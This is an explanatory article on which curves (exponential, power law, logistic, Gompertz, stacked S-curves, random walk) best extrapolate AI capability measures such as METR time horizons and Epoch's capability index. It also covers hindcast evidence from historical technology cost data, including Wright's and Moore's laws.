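# Which curves best extrapolate AI capability trends: the evidence from out-of-sample forecasts

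## The curves, the quantities they describe and how forecasts are tested

Forecasts of AI progress usually start from past measurements, such as the test scores of successive models or the amount of computation used to train them. The forecaster picks a type of equation, called the functional form, adjusts its constants until the curve fits the measurements closely, and extends the curve to predict future values. Two forms can fit the same dozen points closely and then give very different forecasts, so it helps to know which forms have predicted data that was not used to fit them.

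Data on past models may not settle which curve to extrapolate, as a recent disagreement shows. The evaluation group METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted the product of two S-shaped curves to METR's data for 15 leading models. One curve represents the underlying language model, and the other represents "reasoning", the later training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps. The two projections nearly coincide until about 3 July 2026, after which METR's exponential keeps getting steeper while the product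 of S-curves flattens out. Ge and colleagues conceded in February 2026 that the data alone could not rule out either projection.

### The functional forms

An exponential trend grows or shrinks by a constant percentage per unit of time:

y(t) = a·e^(bt)

Here a is the value at time zero, b is the growth rate, which is negative for a falling cost, and e is about 2.718. Taking logarithms gives ln y = ln a + bt, so an exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The doubling time is 0.69/b. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on leading chips had roughly doubled every year since 1959. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of trend extrapolation, says that researchers now apply a generalised "Moore's law" to any technology that improves exponentially with time.

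A power law relates y to some other quantity X:

y = a·X^b

In a power law, each doubling of X multiplies y by the same factor, 2^b. With b = −0.32, for example, every doubling of X cuts a cost to 80% of what it was. The plot is straight only if both axes are logarithmic. Calling a trend a power law is of little use without saying what X is. In Wright's law X is cumulative production, and in the related Goddard's law it is a single year's production. In AI scaling experiments X is often the amount of computation used for training.

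A power law in time, y = a·t^b, has a percentage growth rate of b/t, which falls over time, whereas an exponential's stays constant. But a power law in production, y = a·X^b, is also an exponential in time if production grows exponentially, because substituting X = e^(gt) gives y = a·e^(bgt). Moore's law (an exponential in time) and Wright's law (a power law in production) then fit the same history equally well, and their forecasts differ only if production's growth rate changes.

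The logistic curve adds a ceiling, L:

y(t) = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt))

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) presents the logistic curve as an exponential with a damping term that starts tiny and comes to dominate. In the notation above, the rate of change is by − by²/L. The growth rate is 99% of the pure exponential's at 1% of the ceiling, 90% at 10%, and 50% at half the ceiling. The gain per year is largest at half the ceiling, which is the inflection point, and the curve is symmetric about that point.

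The Gompertz curve also levels off, but it is lopsided:

y(t) = L·e^(−a·e^(−bt))

The Gompertz curve's inflection point comes at 37% of its ceiling, and its percentage growth rate shrinks steadily from the start. If yearly gains peak when a technology stands at 100 units, a logistic curve implies a ceiling of 200 and a Gompertz curve implies one of about 272.

A hyperbolic curve goes the other way and reaches infinity at a finite date, t_s:

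y(t) = C / (t_s − t)

To double, y needs the remaining time to halve, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve of this family to world population and arrived at infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had 24 estimates spanning almost two thousand years, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, who adds that population was actually ahead of the curve's schedule in 1994. Newer figures plotted in *End of the world in 2026?* leave the curve around 2000. The forecast had therefore held for more than three decades before it failed. (Von Foerster did not take the infinity literally, as the magazine Time reported when the paper came out.)

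A quantity can also grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity. Ord gives the example of monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If that pattern continued, the quantity would follow e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, though a forecaster might mistake the early growth for the start of a hyperbola.

Technologies often advance by replacement, with one generation levelling off as another takes over. Stacked logistics model this by adding or multiplying S-curves, one per generation. The envelope is the curve traced by the best generation available at each point in time. Suppose a new generation arrives every five years with a ceiling ten times the last one's. Over several decades the envelope is close to an exponential that grows tenfold every five years, even though each generation follows an S-curve. It stays close to exponential only while new generations keep arriving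 every five years and raising the ceiling tenfold.

Ge and colleagues prove what happens when the supply runs out. They multiply k logistic curves whose inflection points lie a distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Before the first inflection point, the product grows as e^(kx). Between the first and the last, it is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), so the growth rate drops by about one unit with each inflection point passed. Beyond the last, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. A stack of two, like the one they fitted to METR's data, must therefore plateau eventually. They acknowledge this and leave people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming.

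The random walk with drift drops the idea of a fixed curve:

ln y(t+1) = ln y(t) + μ + ε(t)

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of the quantity changes each period by an average growth μ, the drift, plus a random shock ε. The central forecast for h periods ahead is the latest log value plus μh. Because the forecast starts from the latest observation, past shocks shift it permanently, whereas a fitted exponential treats them as temporary deviations from its trend line. The combined spread of future shocks grows with the square root of h. According to Tsai and colleagues, Farmer and Lafond used this model in 2016 to forecast the cost of solar modules. The expected path was a fall of around 10% a year, with a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

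### Four quantities to forecast

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right, so it lies between 0 and 100%, and an exponential curve cannot describe it for long. The practical range can be narrower. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and, where some questions are faulty, the best attainable score counts as 1. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the questions in the first three tiers had errors.

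Time horizon has no maximum in principle. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. For each AI model they then fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β·(ln h − ln t))

In this equation t is the human time for the task, β sets how sharply success falls off with length, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half. GPT-2, from 2019, had an estimated horizon of 2 seconds and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long. Such a range needs a logarithmic axis, on which METR fitted a straight line with a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Each point is itself an estimate from a statistical model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's data in other ways and finds a model that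 predicts task success better overall than the standard one.

A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It represents a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch estimates C, D and α together from the table of scores. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the units and the zero point are arbitrary, so these values don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

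Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a physical count with a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model used twice as much as another. Amodei and Hernandez, whom Kwa and colleagues cite, found that training compute doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. However, it is an input to training and only indirectly measures the resulting model's capability.

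### The same progress on different scales

The ECI of the best models has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's guide to the index says that, when the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase in time horizon every year. The conversion is rough and may drift as both measures change. Whatever the exact figure, a linear rise in the ECI implies exponential growth in time horizon if the logarithm of time horizon is a linear function of the index, which is the relation fitted in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

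The same progress is linear, exponential or S-shaped depending on what the vertical axis measures. If C rises steadily in Epoch's equation, the expected score on a single benchmark follows a logistic curve over time. The steepness of that curve depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and about 35 on the machine-learning test WeirdML. At 14 points a year, that would take about eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

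It is unclear whether any of these axes is the right one. Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a 10-point gain on the ECI should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This relies on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve, with only the curve's position and slope varying between benchmarks. A different S-shaped curve relating capability to score would space the models differently. Ord finds the same ambiguity in chess, where Elo ratings are the logarithm of a measure of playing strength. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen roughly exponentially.

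Even the presence of a ceiling can depend on the scale. Ord compares the percentage of tasks a system gets right with the average time it runs before making a mistake. As the percentage approaches 100, the time between mistakes approaches infinity. The same progress would flatten out when plotted as a percentage but might look like a hyperbola when plotted as time between mistakes. The claim that "AI progress is exponential" is therefore incomplete without a quantity and a scale.

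### Fitting a curve and testing it

Fitting a curve usually means choosing the constants that minimise the average squared gap between the curve and the data. That average, measured on the data used for the fit, is the in-sample error. It also depends heavily on the scale used to measure the gaps. Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons and got an in-sample error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But they had minimised gaps in minutes, while METR had minimised gaps in logarithms. When gaps are measured in minutes, early models have little effect on the fit. A curve that puts GPT-2 at one minute instead of two seconds is off by a factor of 30 but adds less than 1 to the sum of squares, whereas a 20-minute miss on o3 adds 400. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.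 The S-curve's lower error is weak evidence that it will forecast better, because it was fitted to minimise that error and the exponential was not.

Extra constants also make a curve more likely to overfit, which means fitting the noise in the sample as well as the trend. A polynomial with as many constants as data points can pass through every point, for an in-sample error of zero, and then give absurd forecasts. Kwa and colleagues had only 12 frontier models, and a two-constant exponential already accounted for at least 96% of the variation in log time horizon. They tried linear and hyperbolic curves, which fitted poorly, and judged that curves with more constants would be more likely to overfit than to predict well. With so few points, that is a fair reason to prefer the exponential, but it does not guarantee that the trend will stay exponential.

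Out-of-sample error measures how far a curve's predictions are from data that were not used to fit it. To measure it with a hindcast, the analyst picks a past cut-off date, fits the curve only to earlier data and compares the forecast with what happened later. In one study that Tsai and colleagues review, researchers fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts up to 2014 and checked it against counts from 2014 to 2018. The result of a single hindcast may depend on the cut-off chosen. A rolling-origin hindcast therefore moves the cut-off forward one step at a time, refits the curve at each step and groups the errors by forecast horizon, which is the time between the cut-off and the date being forecast. Farmer and Lafond used a moving window of this kind to test forecasts for 53 technologies.

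In an invented example of the procedure, a quantity takes the values 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 and 160 in years 1 to 6. The exponential rule starts from the latest value and multiplies by the average yearly growth factor for each year ahead. The linear rule adds the average yearly increase instead. The first forecasts use only the values from years 1 to 3.

| Data up to | Year forecast | Actual | Exponential | Log error | Straight line | Log error |
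|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 4 | 80 | 80 | 0.00 | 55 | −0.37 |
| Year 3 | 5 | 120 | 160 | 0.29 | 70 | −0.54 |
| Year 3 | 6 | 160 | 320 | 0.69 | 85 | −0.63 |
| Year 4 | 5 | 120 | 160 | 0.29 | 103 | −0.15 |
| Year 4 | 6 | 160 | 320 | 0.69 | 127 | −0.23 |
| Year 5 | 6 | 160 | 223 | 0.33 | 148 | −0.08 |

The log error is the natural logarithm of forecast divided by actual value. It is positive when the forecast was too high, and it treats a forecast of double the true value as exactly as bad as a forecast of half. To turn it into a factor, ignore the sign and raise e to that power: 0.10 is a miss of about 10%, 0.69 a factor of two, 1.10 a factor of three and 2.30 a factor of ten. (With base-10 logarithms a factor of two is 0.30, so it pays to check which base a study uses.)

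One year ahead, the two rules have nearly equal average absolute errors, 0.21 and 0.20. Two years ahead, the straight line does better, with an error of 0.39 against 0.49, or factors of about 1.5 and 1.6. At the end of year 4, the exponential had fitted all four known values perfectly and the straight line had missed the middle two by a wide margin, so anyone choosing by in-sample error would have picked the exponential, the wrong rule.

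Log errors suit quantities such as time horizon, training compute and cost. Percentage points are clearer for benchmark scores, and an index's own points are clearer for an index. Very roughly, an error of 5 ECI points corresponds to a log error of 0.69 in time horizon. Errors can also be expressed as time. If a quantity doubles every 207 days, a forecast of twice the actual value is 207 days early.

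Hindcasts can still make a method look more accurate than it is. The six errors in the table come from only six data points, and most of them reflect the same slowdown after year 4, so they are far from six independent tests. An analyst who tries ten forms and reports the one with the best hindcast has also used the hidden data to choose the form. The use of later data can be harder to spot with a capability index. Epoch AI estimates the ECI from all its data at once, so a new benchmark result can slightly shift the scores of models released years earlier. A strict hindcast from 2024 would have to recompute the index from the results available in 2024.

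## What the mathematics allows early data to show about a ceiling

A logistic curve starts out almost as an exponential, so a forecaster with only early data has to look for a small difference between the two. That difference has an exact size. It is easiest to see with the logistic written in terms of its midpoint, t₀, the date at which it reaches half its ceiling:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

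Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is close to this exponential:

E(t) = L·e^(b(t − t₀))

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

y/E = 1 − y/L

The logistic therefore falls below its early exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. It is 1% below the exponential at 1% of the ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at the midpoint. With an early doubling time of seven months, the logistic takes two years to climb from 1% to 10% of the ceiling and another 22 months to reach the midpoint.

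When a logistic curve has reached a given fraction of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by the same fraction. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* describes the forecaster's task as telling apart two exponentials with nearly equal growth rates. If a trend began with METR's doubling time of 207 days and has now reached 5% of its ceiling, it would be doubling every 218 days, which is well inside METR's 95% confidence interval.

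### When a bend becomes visible

METR's exponential leaves about 2% of the variation in log time horizon unexplained, according to the figure that Ge and colleagues cite. If the models were spread evenly over the 3,300-fold range between GPT-2 and o3, the typical miss would be about 0.33 in the natural logarithm, or nearly 40%. Some of this is real variation between models rather than measurement error, but it makes a bend just as hard to detect. A single model would fall one typical miss below the early exponential at 28% of the ceiling, and two typical misses below it at 48%, almost the midpoint.

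Even this is too optimistic, because nobody knows the early exponential in advance. The forecaster fits an exponential to all the data, including the part that has started to bend, so the fitted curve lies much closer to the data than the early exponential does. The table below shows the effect for nine points on a perfect logistic, spaced one early doubling time apart. The last two columns compare the gaps at all nine points, taken together, with the noise. A result of about 2 is the usual minimum for treating a bend as real.

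| Latest value as share of ceiling | Typical gap from fitted exponential | R² of the exponential | Gap relative to noise of 0.10 | Gap relative to noise of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 2% | 0.9999 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 11% | 0.995 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 67% | 17% | 0.987 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 22% | 0.973 | 6.6 | 2.0 |

With 10% noise, the bend shows up before the midpoint, but with 33% noise, nine points aren't enough to show it until the curve has reached about 80% of its ceiling. More data help slowly, since doubling the values in the last two columns takes four times as many points. These figures assume that the errors are independent and that the analyst knows what shape of bend to look for.

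R², the share of variation that a fit accounts for, is a poor guide to whether a trend is nearing a ceiling. An exponential fitted to the first half of a logistic has an R² of 0.995, yet four doubling times later its forecast is eight times too high. METR's R² of 0.98 is compatible with both a trend that has no ceiling nearby and one that has already passed its midpoint.

### Estimating the height of the ceiling

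Detecting a bend in the curve is easier than estimating the height of the ceiling. If L doubles and the midpoint moves one doubling time later, E(t) doesn't change. Curves with ceilings at ten, a thousand or a million times the present level can therefore share the same beginning. The date of the midpoint varies much less than the height of the ceiling, because raising the ceiling a thousandfold delays the midpoint by only ten doubling times, or just under six years if each takes seven months.

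*Trying to fit a logistic curve* reports a simulation using 16 random points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, plus noise of 0.05. When the points came only from the first half of the curve, the fitting program failed to find an answer. With points reaching up to 88% of the ceiling, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with points up to 95%, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. The program's failure may partly reflect the software, but a reader who tried another statistical method with 10,000 early points had the same difficulty estimating the ceiling. The reader could estimate the growth rate well, but the ceiling and midpoint remained uncertain because a change in one could offset a change in the other. In a similar exercise in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier recovered the correct curve only once the data began to level off.

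Late data help locate a ceiling but can leave the growth rate uncertain. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, cite work by Daly and colleagues in which early observations of a growth process were sensitive to its growth rate and largely insensitive to its ceiling. Past the inflection point, this reversed. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) likewise reports that early and middle data left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings, while middle and late data were not enough to determine the growth rate and starting level.

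Once the data cover most of the curve, the estimate of the ceiling can be quite precise. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic to the cumulative output of US crude oil from traditional extraction. The data cover 85% of the curve, and the estimated ceiling has a margin of ±2.8% at 95% confidence. That margin assumes that the logistic is the right functional form. The series also excludes oil from newer methods, so the ceiling applies to one generation of technology, not to US oil output as a whole.

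It is hard to say where between these extremes an estimate becomes usable. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* gives a rule of thumb, based on about 35,000 fits to simulated data, for cases where the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, some researchers distrust any ceiling estimated before the curve's midpoint.

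All of this assumes the curve is a logistic, whose growth rate falls in a straight line as the quantity rises. Sandberg and colleagues consider a process that grows as a pure exponential up to half its ceiling and then starts to slow. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point would contain no information about the ceiling. Fitting a logistic to them would still produce an estimate of L, but the estimate would come from the choice of equation.

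This can happen whenever early and late growth depend on different things. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics. In each, a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity or incubation period. The two case counts were indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverged sharply. The same could happen with a new product if its first buyers have little in common with the majority.

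A real slowdown does not have to lead to a ceiling either. *Predictability* (2020), a study of epidemics under lockdown, shows that confinement may only move an outbreak from exponential growth to slower exponential growth. A logistic or Gompertz curve would turn that slowdown into a plateau, because in both equations growth that slows must eventually stop.

### Adding S-curves

A worked example shows how closely a sum of S-curves can follow an exponential. Suppose a new generation of technology reaches its midpoint every two years, with a ceiling ten times the previous one's. Tenfold growth in 24 months means a doubling time of 24 × (log 2 / log 10), or 7.2 months, close to METR's figure for time horizons. Suppose also that each generation doubles every three months in its early phase. In the table, generation A has a ceiling of 100 and generation B has one of 1,000.

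| Month | Older generations | A | B | Later generations | Total | Steady exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 50 | 4 | 0.2 | 65 | 59 |
| 6 | 11 | 80 | 15 | 0.6 | 107 | 104 |
| 12 | 11 | 94 | 59 | 3 | 167 | 185 |
| 18 | 11 | 98 | 200 | 10 | 320 | 329 |
| 24 | 11 | 100 | 500 | 41 | 651 | 586 |

The total stays within about 12% of the exponential, and the pattern repeats every two years at ten times the size. Measured over half a year, the total's doubling time varies between about six and nine months. An analyst who saw only the slow period from month 6 to month 12 might conclude that the trend was ending just before generation B took over. With noise of 33%, the variation would be hard to see.

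Suppose that generation B has no successor. At month 24, with B at its midpoint, the total is 611 instead of 651, a shortfall of 6%. The shortfall grows to 15% at month 30 and 37% at month 36. By month 48 the total has leveled off at about 1,100, a sixth of what the exponential pattern would have given. The trend appears to continue until well after the last generation has passed its midpoint, so a good fit to past data is little evidence that another generation is coming.

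The growth in the ceilings also matters, because if every generation had the same ceiling, the total would rise in a straight line, by a fixed amount every two years.

### Multiplying S-curves

Technologies may also multiply one another's effects. Ge and colleagues argue that this suits language models, since training in reasoning is useless without a capable base model and makes a capable one much better. Their theorem, that a product f of k equal logistics grows exponentially, slows down and then plateaus, comes with exact bounds for the first two phases. They hold if the inflection points, at times α, 2α and so on up to kα, lie at least 2 units apart:

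- For x ≤ 0, f lies between one fifth of e^(kx)·e^(−αk(k+1)/2) and the whole of it.
- For x between jα and (j + 1)α, with j from 0 to k − 1, f lies between (1/20)·exp(−(α/2)(k − j + 1)(k − j)) and exp(−(α/2)(k − j − 1)(k − j)).

The proof splits the components into two groups. Those past their inflection points are each between a half and 1, and their product is at least a quarter, which explains the plateau. Those before their inflection points are each roughly e^(x − iα), where i is the component's number, and multiplying them adds their exponents.

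The bounds for the middle phase are loose. With α = 2 and three components still to go, the upper bound is about 8,000 times the lower one. The growth rate gives a sharper picture, and differentiating ln f gives it exactly:

growth rate of f = k − [σ(x − α) + σ(x − 2α) + … + σ(x − kα)]

Each component adds one unit to the growth rate while it is far below its ceiling, half a unit at its inflection point and almost nothing later. With four well-separated components and an initial doubling time of 7 months, the doubling time lengthens to about 9 months once the first component has levelled off, to 14 after the second and to 28 after the third. Growth stops once the fourth levels off. Ge and colleagues describe progress as continuing exponentially until the last inflection point, but with a base that decays. On a logarithmic axis, this growth bends steadily downwards, so it is not an exponential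 trend in the usual sense.

The gradual slowdown depends on the theorem's simplifying assumption that all k components grow from the beginning. In the model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, reasoning instead contributes a factor of 1 + γr, where r is the quality of reasoning and γ is its weight. The factor equals 1 for models without reasoning, so it has no effect before reasoning arrives. Suppose every component were a factor that started at 1 and eventually multiplied the total by ten, with a new one arriving every two years. The product would then grow at a steady average rate, again doubling about every seven months, and would level off only after the last component. Whether growth slows gradually or stays steady and then stops therefore depends on when the components start to contribute.

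In either version, growth stays exponential only if new components keep arriving. Each new component needs a higher ceiling than the last if the components are added, but can contribute the same multiplier if they are multiplied. Ge and colleagues therefore interpret METR's exponential as a forecast that breakthroughs will continue.

### Envelope curves in technological forecasting

Forecasters used successive S-curves and their envelopes long before language models. Jantsch (1967), in *Technological forecasting in perspective*, surveyed the young field for the OECD. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, credited that survey as his source for two models by Hartman and Isenson, which derived S-shaped growth of knowledge from factors such as the number of researchers and the chance that a meeting between two of them would produce something new. Ayres also named Lenz (1962)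 and Price (1963) as early users of the analogy with biological growth.

Ayres wanted to explain why the S-curves come in succession. He argued that a breakthrough opens a new area of research, where gains come quickly at first and then shrink until progress reaches a barrier set by natural laws or the properties of materials. In an example he took from the management consultant Richard Foster, the first $60 million of research on rayon cord for tyres raised its performance by 800%, the next $15 million by 25% and the last $25 million by 5%. By then nylon was better, and polyester was improving quickly. This curve plots performance against research spending, not time, so a company that spent faster would have moved along it sooner. Ayres thought breakthroughs were far from random, but he conceded that their exact timing was very difficult to predict.

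Later work made it possible to fit the idea by computer. *Logistic Substitution Model and Technological Forecasting* (Kucharavy and De Guio, 2009) recounts that Perrin Meyer proposed a sum of two logistics in 1994 and that others extended it to any number. As an example, Meyer fitted two S-curves to the count of US nuclear weapons tests. He linked the first, centred on 1963, to the race for bigger bombs and the second, centred on 1983, to work on reliability and tactical weapons. Kucharavy and De Guio admit that experts may need several weeks to find a realistic interpretation of such a fit. Each extra logistic also adds three constants, which makes overfitting more likely. The method can only estimate curves that have already begun, so forecasting an envelope requires assuming when the next curve will start and how high it will go.

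### Do all exponentials become S-curves?

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on AI forecasting, accepts that no process can grow forever but argues that we can't infer from this when growth will slow. The essay responds to people who, as often happens, answer an exponential forecast by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. The essay's examples include United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline levelling off while the real rates kept falling.

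Oil shows that a peak can be hard to date even when the supply is finite and the data are plentiful. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert had good reasons to expect output to follow a bell-shaped curve. Sandberg and colleagues recount that he predicted a US peak around 1970 and a world peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters since then have repeatedly predicted that the world peak was near, but world production has kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues regard this as typical of fitted S-curves, which tend to place the inflection point near the present and the ceiling near twice the current level.

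Strictly, the argument for the slogan supports only part of it. A limit rules out endless exponential growth, but growth can also stop abruptly, overshoot and collapse, or settle into a slower exponential for a long time. If the limit is a million times the present level, a quantity that doubles every seven months could follow its exponential closely for another decade.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law for someone who knows nothing about the process. This is the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. The essay dates the current AI trend from 2019, so it predicts about seven more years and a 22% chance, calculated as 2/(7 + 2), that the trend will end within two years. Seven years is the median under this formula and the average is infinite, although the essay refers to an average. The result depends heavily on the starting date. If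 a new trend were taken to have begun two years ago, the chance of its ending within the next two would be 50%. Sandberg and colleagues allow this kind of reasoning for the date of an inflection point when the starting date is known, but they urge caution.

### What knowledge of the process adds

An independent estimate of the ceiling removes most of the difficulty. Suppose a quantity that doubles every seven months has reached 5% of a known ceiling. If it follows a logistic, its midpoint is 30 months away. If the ceiling is ten times higher, the midpoint is about 53 months away, so even a tenfold error in the ceiling shifts the date by less than two years. For an epidemic, the size of the population sets an upper limit on total infections, and a model of transmission may imply a lower one. In the simplest model, if each case initially infects three others, the population reaches herd immunity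 after two thirds of it have been infected. Early in an outbreak, however, the number of people each case infects is uncertain, and people change their behaviour in response to forecasts.

Knowing the growth rate should help to estimate the ceiling too. Sandberg and colleagues tested this 500 times, each time drawing five noisy points from the first 27% of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. The test makes both methods look more accurate than they are, because Sandberg and colleagues assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

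The airspeed record shows how engineering and economics can help predict a ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the record to three or four generations of engine, starting with propellers and turbojets, each of which improved until it reached its limits. An S-curve fitted to propeller aircraft might have predicted the propeller's ceiling, but it would not have predicted the jet. The essay puts the last generation's limit at about 3,500 km/h and argues that a good engineer could have worked that out, and that an economist could have foreseen that no country would pay for the next generation.

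The figure matches the record that the SR-71, an American spy plane, set in 1976. The rocket-powered X-15 had already exceeded 7,200 km/h in 1967, so the record was not a physical limit on flight. It stood because of engine type, the rules for what counts and a lack of reasons to spend more. Airliners faced a different limit. Ayres explains that turbulence and the power needed rise sharply near the speed of sound, so Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as slower aircraft and lost money despite its high fares. A forecaster who knew this could have predicted that passenger speeds would level off just below the speed of sound, even while military records kept rising.

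Experts can also be wrong about barriers. Ayres's examples include Herbert Simon's failed prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess players within ten years. In 1987, Ayres observed that progress in computer chess had slowed and that nobody was still predicting how long the gap would last. Ten years later, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

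## Tests on historical costs: exponential trends and power laws

Simulations show how hard it is to see a bend coming, but not how often real trends bend. Researchers have studied this using the costs of older technologies, because dozens of them have yearly records long enough for a hindcast. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected the inflation-adjusted unit cost and yearly production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer. Each series ran for 10 to 39 years without a gap.

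### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested six laws that earlier writers had proposed. The oldest comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of the cost of building aeroplanes.

| Law | What the logarithm of cost depends on | How it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Log of cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Log of cumulative production up to the year before | Much like Wright |
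| Moore (generalised) | Time | Close behind Wright, slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | Log of the current year's production | Worst at short forecast horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Logs of current and of earlier production | Worse far ahead |
| Nordhaus | Time and log of cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

For each technology, they ran a rolling-origin hindcast from every feasible cut-off year, fitting each law by least squares. This produced 7,549 errors for each of the five laws other than Nordhaus's, or 37,745 in total. Wright's law predicts the cost at a given level of production, not at a given date, so its hindcasts used actual production from later years, which a forecaster at the time would have had to guess.

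Errors far ahead are larger than errors close to the cut-off, and they vary more. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the error's size grew in a nearly straight line:

√|log error| = a + b·h

In this equation h is the forecast horizon in years, and the logarithm is to base 10. The starting value a lay between 0.16 and 0.19 for all five laws, and the slope b between 0.024 and 0.028. The paper summarises the slope as 2.5% a year, meaning that the square root of the log error rises by about 0.025 a year. This is different from a cost forecast getting 2.5% worse each year. To find the error in the cost itself, square the result of the equation and then raise 10 to that power. The table does this for a = 0.175 and b = 0.025.

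| Years ahead | Square root of log error | Log error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.04 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.09 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.425 | 0.18 | a factor of 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.675 | 0.46 | a factor of 2.9 |

The choice of law made little difference to the size of the errors. Ten years ahead, a law with the lowest a and the lowest b in the range would typically miss by a factor of 1.4, and one with the highest of both by a factor of 1.7. The difference between Wright's and Moore's laws was smaller still. Moore's errors grew faster with the forecast horizon, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

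Nordhaus's law fitted the past well and forecast badly, which is the usual sign of overfitting. It has only one more constant than Moore's or Wright's law, but that constant is unusually harmful to forecasts. Suppose the natural logarithm of a cost falls by 0.10 a year while that of cumulative production grows by 0.20. Nordhaus's law can fit this past perfectly with all of the fall due to time, with all of it due to production and an exponent of −0.5, or with an exponent of −1 and a cost that would otherwise rise by 0.10 a year. With real data, noise determines which version fits best. If production growth then slows to 0.10 a year, the first version predicts that the cost will keep falling by 0.10 a year, the second predicts a fall of 0.05 and the third predicts no fall.

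### Sahal's identity

Wright's and Moore's laws nearly tie because they coincide when production grows exponentially. Devendra Sahal worked out how their constants are related in 1979. Suppose that cost falls at rate m and cumulative production grows at rate g:

y = B·e^(−mt) and x = A·e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives

y = B·(x/A)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g, and it appears whether or not production has any influence on cost.

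The identity holds closely in real data. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated the three quantities separately for 51 products. For solar modules, the log of cost fell by 0.121 a year and the log of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year, which implies an exponent of 0.381. Fitting Wright's law directly gave 0.380, so cost fell by 23% with each doubling of production. For transistors, the implied and fitted exponents were 0.856 and 0.849. The match was poorer for wind turbines (0.106 and 0.071), whose production grew much more erratically.

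A strong fit to Wright's law is weak evidence of learning by doing. In a nine-year series for isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent, cost fell by about 4% a year while cumulative production grew by only 2.3% a year. The fitted exponent of 1.68 implies that doubling cumulative production would cut the cost by 69%. But cumulative production rose by only about a fifth over the period observed, and at that rate it would take 30 years to double.

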